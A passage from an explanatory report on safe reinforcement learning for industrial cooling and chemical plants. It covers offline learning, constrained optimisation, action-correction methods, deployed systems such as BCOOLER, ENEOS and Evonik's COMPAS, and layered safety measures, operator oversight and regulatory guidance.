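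Tonini and colleagues reduced this to about 0.03 seconds with a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data with a few representative points. With 20 or 30 points, the intervals covered about 94% of the test readings overall but only 83% for the second tank. On the two-variable system, the intervals from a sparse model with 20 points covered 5%. An engineer who speeds up the model therefore has to check its intervals again before using them in a filter.

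The filter also needs a rule for calculations that don't finish in time, because sending the unchecked proposal would remove the protection just when the problem is hardest to solve. A predictive filter can instead apply the next action from its last successful plan. If that plan covers ten one-minute steps and the filter has already applied the first, it has nine minutes of actions left before the terminal controller has to take over.

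## Moving from logged data to live reinforcement learning

A safety filter can block bad actions, but a separate method has to propose good ones. With reinforcement learning, engineers usually train a first policy on the plant's records or in a simulator. They keep the policy close to actions that the data cover, let it control the plant, add the new readings to the data and retrain it.

Each round can go slightly beyond the data from the previous one. If the hypothetical chiller plant has records only at 26 °C, and engineers allow each policy to go 1 °C colder than its data, the plant needs four rounds to reach 22 °C. But if every policy repeats a single setpoint, the new records will cover as narrow a range as the old ones. Engineers can collect more varied data in the same time by alternating between several policies, such as one that uses colder water and one that runs the pumps faster,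 as long as each passes the same safety checks.

### Starting in a simulator

In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), a learned controller for a simulated data centre outperformed the simulator's built-in controller by 22%. The project planned to move to a real IBM data centre. A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, and its performance usually drops on the real plant. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) add in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that detailed dynamic simulators are slow, expensive to maintain and unavailable for most chemical processes.

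A rough simulator can still provide a starting point. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for batch bioprocesses in which the policy trains at length on an approximate model and then continues learning on the process itself. They also describe a real deployment in which a policy controlled the acidity of open photobioreactors, which grow microorganisms in sunlight. The policy first learned from records to imitate a PID controller, and the team then fine-tuned it daily on the running process. It held the setpoint better than before and adjusted the control input less.

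### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without trying any actions. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ·max Q(s⁺, a⁺)

where r is the reward for the present step, s⁺ is the next state, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible next action a⁺, including actions that never occur in the records.

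This biases the estimates upwards. Suppose five untried actions are each really worth 100, and the network estimates their values at 90, 97, 101, 102 and 110. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 110. Training then uses 110 to estimate the value of the step before, so the error spreads. An offline learner can't discover the mistake by trying the action, as a learner on a live plant would.

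Most remedies keep the policy within the support of the data, meaning the actions recorded in similar states. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores their rewards. Other methods penalise the policy more the further its action is from the recorded one. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating such actions and instead estimates the value of the better recorded ones.

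If the old controller always took the same action in a given state, the support there is a single action, which leaves little room for improvement. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* that most offline methods need a lot of data and cope poorly with new situations because their restrictions are so conservative. They propose a more data-efficient algorithm called TELS.

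The records are also a poor basis for judging the new policy before it goes live. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance by weighting each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability that the old one would have. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic. As soon as the new policy chooses a different action, the weight is zero and the run provides no information. In the chiller plant, a log recorded entirely at 26 °C cannot be used to estimate how well a policy that always chooses 24 °C would perform.

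### Why a penalty learns a limit by crossing it

Reinforcement learning usually describes the plant as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second cost, c, for breaking a limit. The learner looks for the policy that minimises

J = E[Σ γᵗ·costₜ]

subject to

J_c = E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ κ

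where κ is the total violation that the owner will accept on average. As with other limits on averages, good runs can offset a disastrous one. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety and consider it insufficient for most engineering systems.

To solve the problem, many algorithms combine the two costs into one:

J + λ·(J_c − κ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight on violations. The algorithm raises λ while J_c is above κ and lowers it when J_c is below. A penalty method works similarly but keeps the weight fixed.

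Suppose the chiller plant's owner wants a pressure margin of 60 kPa, which means a setpoint of at least 23 °C. The combined cost is then

400 + 2(s − 22)² + λ·(60 − m(s))

and its minimum is at s = 22 + 5λ. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.005 for every kPa that is missing, the first rounds are as follows:

| Round | λ | Setpoint (°C) | Margin (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 22.5 | 50 |
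| 3 | 0.150 | 22.75 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 22.875 | 57.5 |

The setpoint approaches the limit from the unsafe side, so the plant violates the limit in every round. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would leave the plant at 22.5 °C permanently.

Starting with a high λ would avoid this here, but only because the formula for the margin is known. A real learner has to predict violations from data, and designers often set c to 1 when the plant breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. In records of safe operation, every c is zero, so the learned prediction may also be zero everywhere. Multiplying that prediction by a large λ still gives zero, and the learner gets no nonzero c to learn from until the plant first breaks a limit.

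Simulations in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) show how often a controller can break a safety limit while it learns. The air in the simulated server hall had to stay at or below 32 °C, and the reward penalized temperatures outside a narrow band around the target. Over 50 days of learning, or 4,800 control periods, there were more than 1,000 violations. Some exceeded the limit by over 15 °C, even with a target of 21 °C, and lowering the target did not solve the problem.

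### A backup policy for a gas turbine

A learner can get earlier warning from a measure that worsens gradually before the limit. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in 2008 for a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power but also makes the combustion chamber hum, which can damage the turbine. At each step, the controller may change the fuel f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h then becomes

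h⁺ = max(2f⁺h, f⁺/5)

where f⁺ is the new fuel level. The reward for reaching a state is

4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

and any reward below −1 counts as fatal.

At f = 0.7 and h = 4.5, the reward is good (1.20). But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the next three rewards are 0.38, −0.46 and −1.11. Damage is already unavoidable, so this is what Hans and colleagues call a supercritical state. With the same cuts from h = 4.0, the reward never falls below −0.83.

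Their controller therefore predicts the lowest reward that would follow if it took an action and then switched to a trusted backup policy. It tries the action only if the prediction is high enough. Each return to safety gives the learner another example, such as a lowest reward of −0.5, so it can detect the approaching limit without crossing it. It tries the safe actions from its starting state before exploring the states they lead to.

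In both experiments, the controller explored much of the safe region without a fatal step. Policies trained on the resulting data earned average rewards of 1.132 to 1.166, compared with an optimum of 1.166. With a weaker backup policy, learned from 324 recorded steps, the controller rejected more actions and explored less. The results support the idea, but they provide little evidence about a working turbine because the simulation had only two state variables and no random disturbances.

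### Correcting actions with physics

Wang and colleagues add a physical model that checks each action before the simulated cooling system receives it. When the hall has settled, its temperature is approximately

T = T_in + P/(k·f)

where T_in is the temperature of the supplied air, P the servers' power, f the air flow and k a constant. Ordinary records can determine k, and the formula then covers conditions that they do not contain. For example, if the air warms by 10 °C at the usual flow, it will warm by 20 °C at half the flow.

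A version of the model that also describes how the temperature changes over time had an average error below 0.9 °C, using only data from normal control. A neural network with no built-in physics achieved an error below 0.5 °C when its training data included random actions and unsafe temperatures, but it predicted unsafe conditions poorly when trained on data from normal control alone. Building physics into the model therefore reduced the need for exploration.

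If the model predicts a temperature above 32 °C, the software makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back within the limit. The policy also starts by imitating the old controller. In a separate test, policies that began this way reached good performance after about 50 days, while those starting from scratch took about 400.

The most realistic test used a record of the load on 4,000 servers:

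| Controller | Total power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | – | – |
| RL with a penalty | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| RL with physical correction | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Same, allowing for a rapid rise in load | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

The last version used 3.4% more power than the penalty method but had about 0.5% as many violations. It assumed that the load would never rise faster than it had in four days of records, and it was tested on the next two days of records, repeated many times. A load that rose faster could cause more violations. In a simpler test, switching to full cooling only after a violation still allowed hundreds of violations in 50 days, compared with five when the physical model was used to correct actions in advance.

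The power savings are harder to transfer to a real plant. The conventional controller adjusted only the temperature of the supplied air, and much of the savings came from the servers' own fans, which ran more slowly in cooler air. A better conventional controller might have achieved some of these savings.

### Correcting actions with a learned cost

Engineers who lack a suitable physical formula can train a network instead. Durkin and colleagues tried this on a simulated polymer reactor whose reaction releases heat and can run out of control at about 365 K. They generated records with randomly tuned PI controllers, running each of three tasks 100 times for 100 hours. The random tunings made the records more varied than those of a plant with one fixed controller. Policies trained on these records by behaviour cloning and implicit Q-learning still settled away from their setpoints.

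The correction uses a network ĉ(s, a) that predicts how far the temperature and polymer concentration will be from their targets. Before sending an action, the software adjusts it in the direction that lowers this prediction:

a_new = a − η·∇ĉ(s, a)

where η is the step size and ∇ĉ contains the slopes with respect to the action. The network's design makes ĉ convex in the action, like a bowl, so a suitably small step cannot lead towards a false minimum. The convex shape also makes the network less accurate. On test data for one task, its average error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network.

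Durkin and colleagues report that offline RL with this correction can outperform traditional control and that it remained stable in all three tasks. But the correction aims only to reduce tracking error and does not check a safety limit. The action with the lowest predicted error may still be unsafe if the prediction is wrong. The policy and the cost network also learn from the same records, so both can be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions.

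### How BCOOLER chose its actions

Luo and colleagues, at DeepMind, Google and Trane, used their controller, BCOOLER, to run the full cycle of acting, collecting data and retraining on two working chiller plants. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. One of the trials ran from July to November 2021. Their paper describes in unusual detail what the method required in practice.

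BCOOLER set 12 values at a time, including the chillers' water temperatures, the cooling towers' temperature, the condenser water flow and the number of pumps to run. Every five minutes, it generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied all 59 action constraints. Most were close to its previous action, with a few further away.

An ensemble of ten neural networks then predicted, for each combination, the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each process variable covered by the 24 other constraints. BCOOLER measured uncertainty by the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions.

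It always counted uncertainty against safety. For a process variable with an upper limit, it rejected any action whose mean prediction plus σ was above the limit. Uncertainty about power counted differently depending on the purpose:

- In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER exploited its knowledge and chose the lowest value of expected power plus σ, so uncertainty counted against an action.
- In the other 5%, it explored. It chose at random but favoured low values of expected power minus σ, so uncertainty counted in an action's favour.

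The chiller plant's earlier estimates of power show the effect, with made-up predictions of the pressure margin added. Each ± is one standard deviation.

| Setpoint (°C) | Power (kW) | Power + σ | Power − σ | Margin (kPa) | Margin − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 418 ± 2 | 420 | 416 | 100 ± 2 | 98 |
| 24 | 412 ± 10 | 422 | 402 | 80 ± 5 | 75 |
| 21 | 415 ± 25 | 440 | 390 | 35 ± 15 | 20 |

With a 30 kPa reserve, the safety rule rejects 21 °C, although that temperature looks best for exploring. The controller then exploits at 25 °C and, when exploring, is more likely to choose 24 °C.

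One standard deviation is a small allowance. Even if the errors were Gaussian and σ were accurate, 16% of predictions for a single upper limit would be too low by more than σ. Luo and colleagues accepted this because the managers allowed occasional small violations. They also found it very hard to get the managers to quantify how bad a violation was, which a penalty method would have required.

Exploring in 5% of decisions meant about 14 exploratory actions a day. BCOOLER did not learn how many chillers to run, because that choice had consequences for at least two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team wrote separate rules for choosing the number of chillers.

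### Models that ignored their actions

The team started with less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller. Models trained on these records often made predictions that did not depend on the actions, yet their average error was low.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested cause and effect directly by changing one action in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what experts and the data suggested. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more power when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW) but less when it needs 800 tons. They collected a few dozen such relations. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average error on these tests, even when its ordinary prediction error was higher.

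To improve the results, the team cut the models' inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions different inputs. The models still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected power. The team then trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. They suspected that the old controller's fixed rules made the number of pumps vary so closely with other conditions that no model could separate their effects.

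BCOOLER collected about 300 samples a day, so it needed a month to gather roughly 10,000 examples. The team retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far because weather, fouling and sensor errors kept changing the plant.

This allowed BCOOLER to adapt to the mismatched thermometers described earlier. The 45 °F limit applied to the sensor in the main supply pipe, but one chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher. BCOOLER learned to request 47 °F from the chiller, which produced 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. If someone had then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same request would have produced water 2 °F too warm.

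### What the alternating-day trial measured

At each site, BCOOLER and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They then weighted the differences by how often each combination occurred. The savings of about 9% and 13% mentioned earlier come from this comparison.

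Alternating days is a strong design because slow changes in weather and equipment affect both controllers. The old controller was also a demanding comparison, since engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites. But both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load. On hot days at high load, the equipment was already close to full capacity, which left less room to improve. Savings over a whole year could therefore be smaller.

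In one trial, the cumulative saving grew with time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model improved with more data, but they also fixed software during the trial, and autumn weather may have made larger savings possible. The trial could not separate these causes. It also could not show how much exploration, the ensemble or the choice of training data contributed, because testing each one would have required another long comparison.

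BCOOLER kept process variables within their limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller's. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team worked with Trane to correct those limits. The comparison suggests that BCOOLER was about as safe as normal operation on these measures, but it averages over a whole trial, so it cannot show whether exploratory actions caused more violations than other actions.

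### Offline learning in a production data centre

BCOOLER's algorithm came from earlier work on Google's data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that a 2016 report of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployments still lags behind the algorithms.

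*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of that evidence. Its policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. The policy adjusted the fans and water valves of the air handling units, the same kind of equipment as in Google's server-floor study, and had to keep the cold aisles at or below 25 °C.

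The team trained it on 15 months of ordinary records from one room and 20 months from the other, with 140,000 and 180,000 samples. They used neither a simulator nor deliberate exploration. Leaving out weights, the policy maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − D

where π(s) is the policy's action and a the recorded one. The squared term keeps the two close together. D measures the disagreement between one learned model that predicts the room's dynamics forward in time and another that predicts them backward. A large disagreement suggests that the models are unreliable for that action.

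The reward includes a penalty for warm aisles that grows smoothly with the temperature T:

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

The cost is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C and 0.69 at the limit. Because it rises before the limit is broken, instead of staying at zero until then, even records without violations contain information about the limit.

The operator first let the policy control only four units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The table shows the units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use.

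| Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None (PID) | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 4 | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These are reductions of 14% to 21%, and the team observed no temperature violations. The result is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is too short to rule out rare failures. If violations occurred at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every four weeks.

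The percentages cover only the air handling units. The largest savings equal about 1% of the servers' energy use in Room A and 1.2% in Room B. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have shifted some work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps' speed or the water temperature when the policy took over, but they did not report the chillers' power.

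The timing also weakens the comparison, because the PID readings come from May and the runs with all units come from late October and November. A longer test in Room B is more convincing. The policy controlled four units for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control, and used less energy than PID at every level of server load. Alternating the two controllers by day, as in the BCOOLER trials, would have better controlled for changes in the weather and equipment.

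Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads, with a cold-aisle temperature limit of 22 °C. Conservative Q-learning kept energy use low but exceeded the limit, while their policy had no violations. Staying close to the data can prevent inflated value estimates, but it doesn't enforce a temperature limit alone. Making the temperature penalty five or ten times larger had little effect on their policy's energy use, so the result did not depend on a finely tuned penalty.

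This deployment shows that a policy learned from routine records can sometimes improve a plant. More than a year of varied server loads, many separately controlled units and a policy that stayed close to recorded actions may have helped. On the test system, the policy saved much less energy without the forward-and-backward check. The team suggests retraining every few months on new data. Without deliberate exploration, those data will mostly reflect the policy's own choices, so later versions could stop improving for the same reason a certainty-equivalent controller can.

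## Limits, fallbacks and human supervision on working plants

A learned policy can stay close to its data and still choose bad actions, and a safety filter fails if the model's real error exceeds the assumed bound. Working plants therefore also need protection that does not depend on the learner's model. Most of this protection is simple and long predates machine learning. It includes fixed limits, alarms, a trusted controller to fall back on and an operator who can take over. Where a failure could hurt people, the plant also needs a separate safety system.

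### One setpoint change, layer by layer

Suppose the invented chiller plant is running at 24 °C and the learning controller requests 21 °C to gather data with colder water. The plant's ordinary control system accepts only setpoints from 22 to 27 °C, so it replaces 21 with 22. It also allows a change of at most 0.5 °C every half hour, so the setpoint reaches 22 °C in four moves over an hour and a half, and operators can read the pressure margin after each move. RL Core's *Safety Guardrails*, a page from a company that sells reinforcement learning for industrial control, lists both kinds of limit, along with operator alarms and an on-off button.

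These limits work even if the learner's model is completely wrong, but they ignore operating conditions. Suppose the buildings' demand for cooling drops once the water is at 22 °C, and the margin falls from 40 kPa by 1 kPa a minute. At 35 kPa an alarm sounds. The operator can switch the learning controller off, but may be busy elsewhere. Five minutes later the margin reaches the owner's 30 kPa reserve, and the control system automatically switches to a backup controller, which in this plant is the old rule of holding 26 °C.

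The handover itself can disturb the plant. The PI loop for the tower fans keeps running, but its setpoint jumps by 4 °C. If its gain K is −5 percentage points of fan speed per degree, the term K·e cuts the fan speed by 20 points at once. Bumpless transfer prevents this by adding 20 points to the integral term I at the moment of handover. The fans then start from their present speed and, with a tuning time T of ten minutes, slow by about 2 points in the first minute. This gradual change suits a handover caused by a lost network connection. When the margin is low, the engineer may prefer the sudden change, because slower fans warm the water and restore the margin.

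A watchdog is a timer that the learning controller must reset regularly, for example once a minute. If the resets stop, the backup takes over.

| Layer | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | A request far outside normal operation | A permitted setpoint in the wrong conditions |
| Rate limit | A sudden jump | A slow move to a bad setpoint |
| Alarm and operator | A margin that shrinks slowly | A change faster than the operator's response |
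| Watchdog | Crashed or disconnected software | Bad setpoints that arrive on time |
| Backup controller | A poor learned policy | A broken fan, or conditions the old rule cannot handle |
| Independent trip | Loss of margin under any controller | A hazard it does not measure |

A shared sensor can defeat most of these layers at once. If the alarm, the handover and the trip all use one pressure sensor that reads 30 kPa too high, the alarm sounds when the real margin is 5 kPa and the handover happens when it is zero. The chiller does not stop until the pressure is 30 kPa below the trip's set level. A separate sensor for the trip solves this. But without a vibration sensor, no layer in the table would detect tower fans shaking loose at a permitted speed.

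### What an independent safety system adds

The chiller's trip mainly protects the machine. A reactor that could injure people needs a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own logic and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a trip point. IEC 61511 is the international standard for such systems in the process industries. The IEC (2026) still sells its second edition, from 2016.

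The standard grades each protective function by how often it may fail when needed. The first edition (IEC, 2003) set the average failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for SIL 2. Designers also have to state how often they expect the plant to need the function, and exploration can make that estimate wrong.

Suppose a reactor needs its high-temperature trip once in ten years, and the trip fails 5% of the time. Unprotected overheating then happens about once in 200 years. If experiments raise the demand to once a year, overheating happens about once in 20 years with the same trip. Restoring the original risk would require a failure probability of 0.5%, which means a SIL 2 function instead of SIL 1. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats a function as low-demand only if the plant needs it no more than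 once a year. Above that rate, engineers have to assess it by its dangerous failures per hour. Engineers running a test campaign should therefore count every demand on the safety system, including those where the trip worked.

Designers may claim little risk reduction for protection inside the ordinary control system. The first edition of IEC 61511 limited the risk reduction factor to below 10. It also barred designers from assuming that a control system built to ordinary standards would cause dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Under the second edition, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, designers may count the control system as at most two protection layers, with a combined risk reduction factor of 100. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* adds that they may count only one if the control system also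 started the event.

A bad exploratory setpoint would be such an event if the learning controller counts as part of the control system. The range limit, rate limit, watchdog and automatic handover would then together be credited with reducing risk by a factor of about 10, and adding more such layers would not increase that credit. These layers are still useful because they prevent trips and lost production, but they cannot replace an SIS where people are at risk.

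Independence also depends on who can change the safety system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, describes designs that range from physically separate control and safety systems to both running in the same processor. Cybersecurity risk increases as the two systems share more. Some plants use one engineering workstation for both, with access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety system. A learning controller should not be able to change trip points or bypass a trip. The IEC also requires a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the SIS's logic.

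### Approving a test and trying it as advice first

A test campaign changes how a plant runs, so it needs the formal review that engineers call management of change. In 2013 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and killed two workers. According to the safety magazine ISHN, investigators found that the company had not properly reviewed two earlier changes, including the installation of valves that could isolate the exchanger. An engineer can widen a setpoint limit in seconds without visibly changing the plant, so this kind of change is easier to overlook than a new valve.

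At the chiller plant, the facility manager could approve the cost and the range of setpoints, and a safety engineer could check the effect on trips. The shift supervisor should be able to refuse a test on the day, as the North Dakota refinery's engineers recommended when they proposed letting operators block a move.

In advisory mode, the software recommends actions and people decide whether to carry them out. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, used this stage before letting reinforcement learning control a distillation column. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The policy learned on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), the control company that supplied it, engineers then checked what the policy would have done during past problems, and experienced operators judged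 its instructions on live data. For six months, when operators accepted a recommended setting, they typed it into the control system themselves, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. The software began to move the valves itself only after this period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active.

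Advisory mode tests only the advice that operators accept. They are most likely to reject unusual actions, which may be the most informative, so those actions are first tried after the software has taken control. Advice also takes work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data-centre operators found the 2016 recommendation system required too much effort and supervision, which led to the automatic version.

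Operators also need clear authority to stop the software. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a colleague of the operators at ENEOS recalls that some of them phoned during the first 35 days of automatic control to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In an emergency, waiting for permission could use up the time the alarm was meant to give them, so a test plan should state that any operator may stop a test without asking.

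After the handover to automatic control, the owner can widen the limits in stages. Google began with a narrow operating range and planned to expand it later. Zhan and colleagues' data centre instead put more cooling units under learned control at each stage. The chiller plant could allow 24 to 26 °C for the first month, then lower the minimum to 23 °C and finally to 22 °C. Each step should depend on the readings as well as the time elapsed. If the first month was mild, there is still no evidence of how the plant runs at 24 °C on a hot day.

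### When to stop a test, and when not to start

Tests should not run during startups, shutdowns or equipment faults, when the plant is harder to predict and operators have less attention to spare. Testing should also stop when a safety function is out of service. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires other measures to cover the risk while the hazard is present, and an experiment would increase that risk.

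The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia shows what can happen when a company ignores such conditions. In EHS Today's *CSB*, the head of the US investigating agency criticises the company for restarting its pesticide unit with unchecked control computers and bypassed interlocks. The company was under pressure to resume production, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*. The CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) also lists disabled interlocks among the safety issues, along with the presence of nonessential workers during startup and upset conditions. Neither accident happened during an exploratory test, but the same precautions apply to risky tests, including keeping people with no role in the test away from the equipment.

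Plant tests have caused harm ranging from lost production to disaster. In Zhu's open-loop test of a distillation column, the test signals were too large, an operator had to step in, and the column later flooded. The best-known accident during a plant test is the Chernobyl explosion of 1986. Operators were testing whether a turbine, slowing down after its steam supply stopped, could power cooling pumps until diesel generators started. The plan called for at least 700 MW of thermal power, but they went ahead at about 200 MW, where the reactor was unstable. They had also disabled a trip that would have shut down the reactor as the test began. The reactor's design was a major cause of the accident, but a firm rule against testing outside the planned power range would have stopped the test from going ahead.

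An abort rule needs numbers that the team agrees on before the test, when nobody is yet trying to rescue a result. The chiller plant's rules might look like this:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Margin below 30 kPa | Hand over to the backup at once |
| Settled margin more than 10 kPa below the prediction | Return to the previous setpoint and check the model |
| No watchdog reset for three minutes | Hand over to the backup |
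| Any trip | End the campaign until engineers have found the cause |

After each move, the rule about predictions allows the campaign to continue only if the model passes the check described earlier. The rule can therefore stop the campaign while there is still plenty of margin.

After the test, the team should compare the predicted and measured responses, count alarms and trips, and ask operators why they intervened. That requires a log of what the learner proposed, what the control system sent and what the equipment did. The log also needs a separate identity for the AI, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends such an identity.

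### Which deployed systems explore

An automatic controller can run a plant for years without ever choosing an action in order to learn from it. Published accounts of industrial deployments often leave unclear whether the controller explored in this way.

Google's 2018 system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions, checked the best of the rest against the operators' safety constraints, and sent them from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again. If the AI violated a constraint, the plant switched smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

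Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. The savings are Google's own figures and use the period before AI control as the baseline, so other changes at the sites could explain part of the gain. The larger training set means the system learned from new plant data, but Gamble and Gao do not mention deliberate exploration, which BCOOLER did use, and discarding uncertain actions reduces exploration.

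The ENEOS controller ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS formally adopted it after almost a year of testing, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The baseline is the steam operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use, and the figure comes from the companies that sell and use the system.

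None of the accounts describes the ENEOS controller as exploring on the live column. It applies a policy from the simulator. Engineers revise the policy between versions, and the plant can return to the earlier version if a new one performs poorly. The accounts differ on whether engineers changed the policy after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement calls the controller robust because the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a shutdown, while the later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started after the April 2022 shutdown. Years of use are good evidence that a fixed policy can run a difficult column, but little evidence about the safety of live experiments.

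Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses a system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. According to a November 2026 article by Evonik, the team simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model it had checked against plant data, then trained fast AI models to reproduce the results. COMPAS shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and an operator makes the final decision. The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and 8.8% less CO₂ in the first applications, but does not explain how it made the comparison.

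Evonik uses simulations because historical records contain only a fraction of the possible plant states. Simulation fills the gaps without risking the plant, provided the physical model is accurate for the missing states. The advice can still move the plant into states it has not run in before. Such plants often keep a safety margin on product quality. COMPAS saves energy by finding operating points that need a smaller margin, so an error in the model could lead to product outside specification.

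| System | Who applies the action | Source of the training data | Deliberate exploration on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Software | Growing plant records | Not described |
| BCOOLER, 2021 | Software | Plant records, including its own | 5% of decisions |
| ENEOS, since 2022 | Software | Simulator | Not described |
| Evonik COMPAS, 2026 | Operator | Simulations checked against plant data | Not described |

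RL Core advertises an agent that tests new setpoints on a live plant and adapts to changes in the plant. The vendor's page gives no results from a working plant, so it isn't evidence of how safely the agent explores.

### What regulators ask for

CISA's voluntary guidance advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends testing away from production first and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. AI systems should preferably receive data that the plant sends out, without permanent access to the plant's network. This is easy for an advisory system like COMPAS, but a cloud controller that sends back a setpoint every five minutes needs a connection back into the plant, which the plant has to secure.

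The guidance also warns that operators can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Every fallback that ends with a person taking over depends on that skill. At ENEOS, the operators who once adjusted the valves every 15 minutes now mostly watch. Regular periods of manual operation would keep them in practice, though the plant would use some extra steam.

Learning during operation is harder to justify than applying a fixed policy. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, concludes that the safety case for a continuously learning system would have to cover every way its behaviour could change, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Nuclear plants face stricter demands than chiller plants, but the difficulty applies to any plant whose controller keeps learning. BCOOLER retrained its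 networks every day, so a test of Monday's version gave only indirect evidence of how Friday's would behave.

A plant can explore without this problem by keeping the policy fixed during approved tests. Engineers then retrain the policy offline and check the new version before it takes over. The plant improves more slowly, but each version has its own test record. Adelard also recommends that methods for approving AI start with limited control, such as changing one parameter within a preset range, before moving to full autonomy. Exploring a setpoint between fixed limits is an example of such limited control.

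Existing law in Britain applies to AI, and HSE requires a risk assessment for any use that affects health and safety at work. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. According to an HSE presentation (2025), which does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy, hazard studies designed for conventional systems miss risks such as dependence on training data and gradual changes in the process. A conventional study of the chiller plant would cover what happens if the condenser water gets too cold, but a study of a learning controller would also have to cover what it will do after a month of training on readings from a faulty thermometer.
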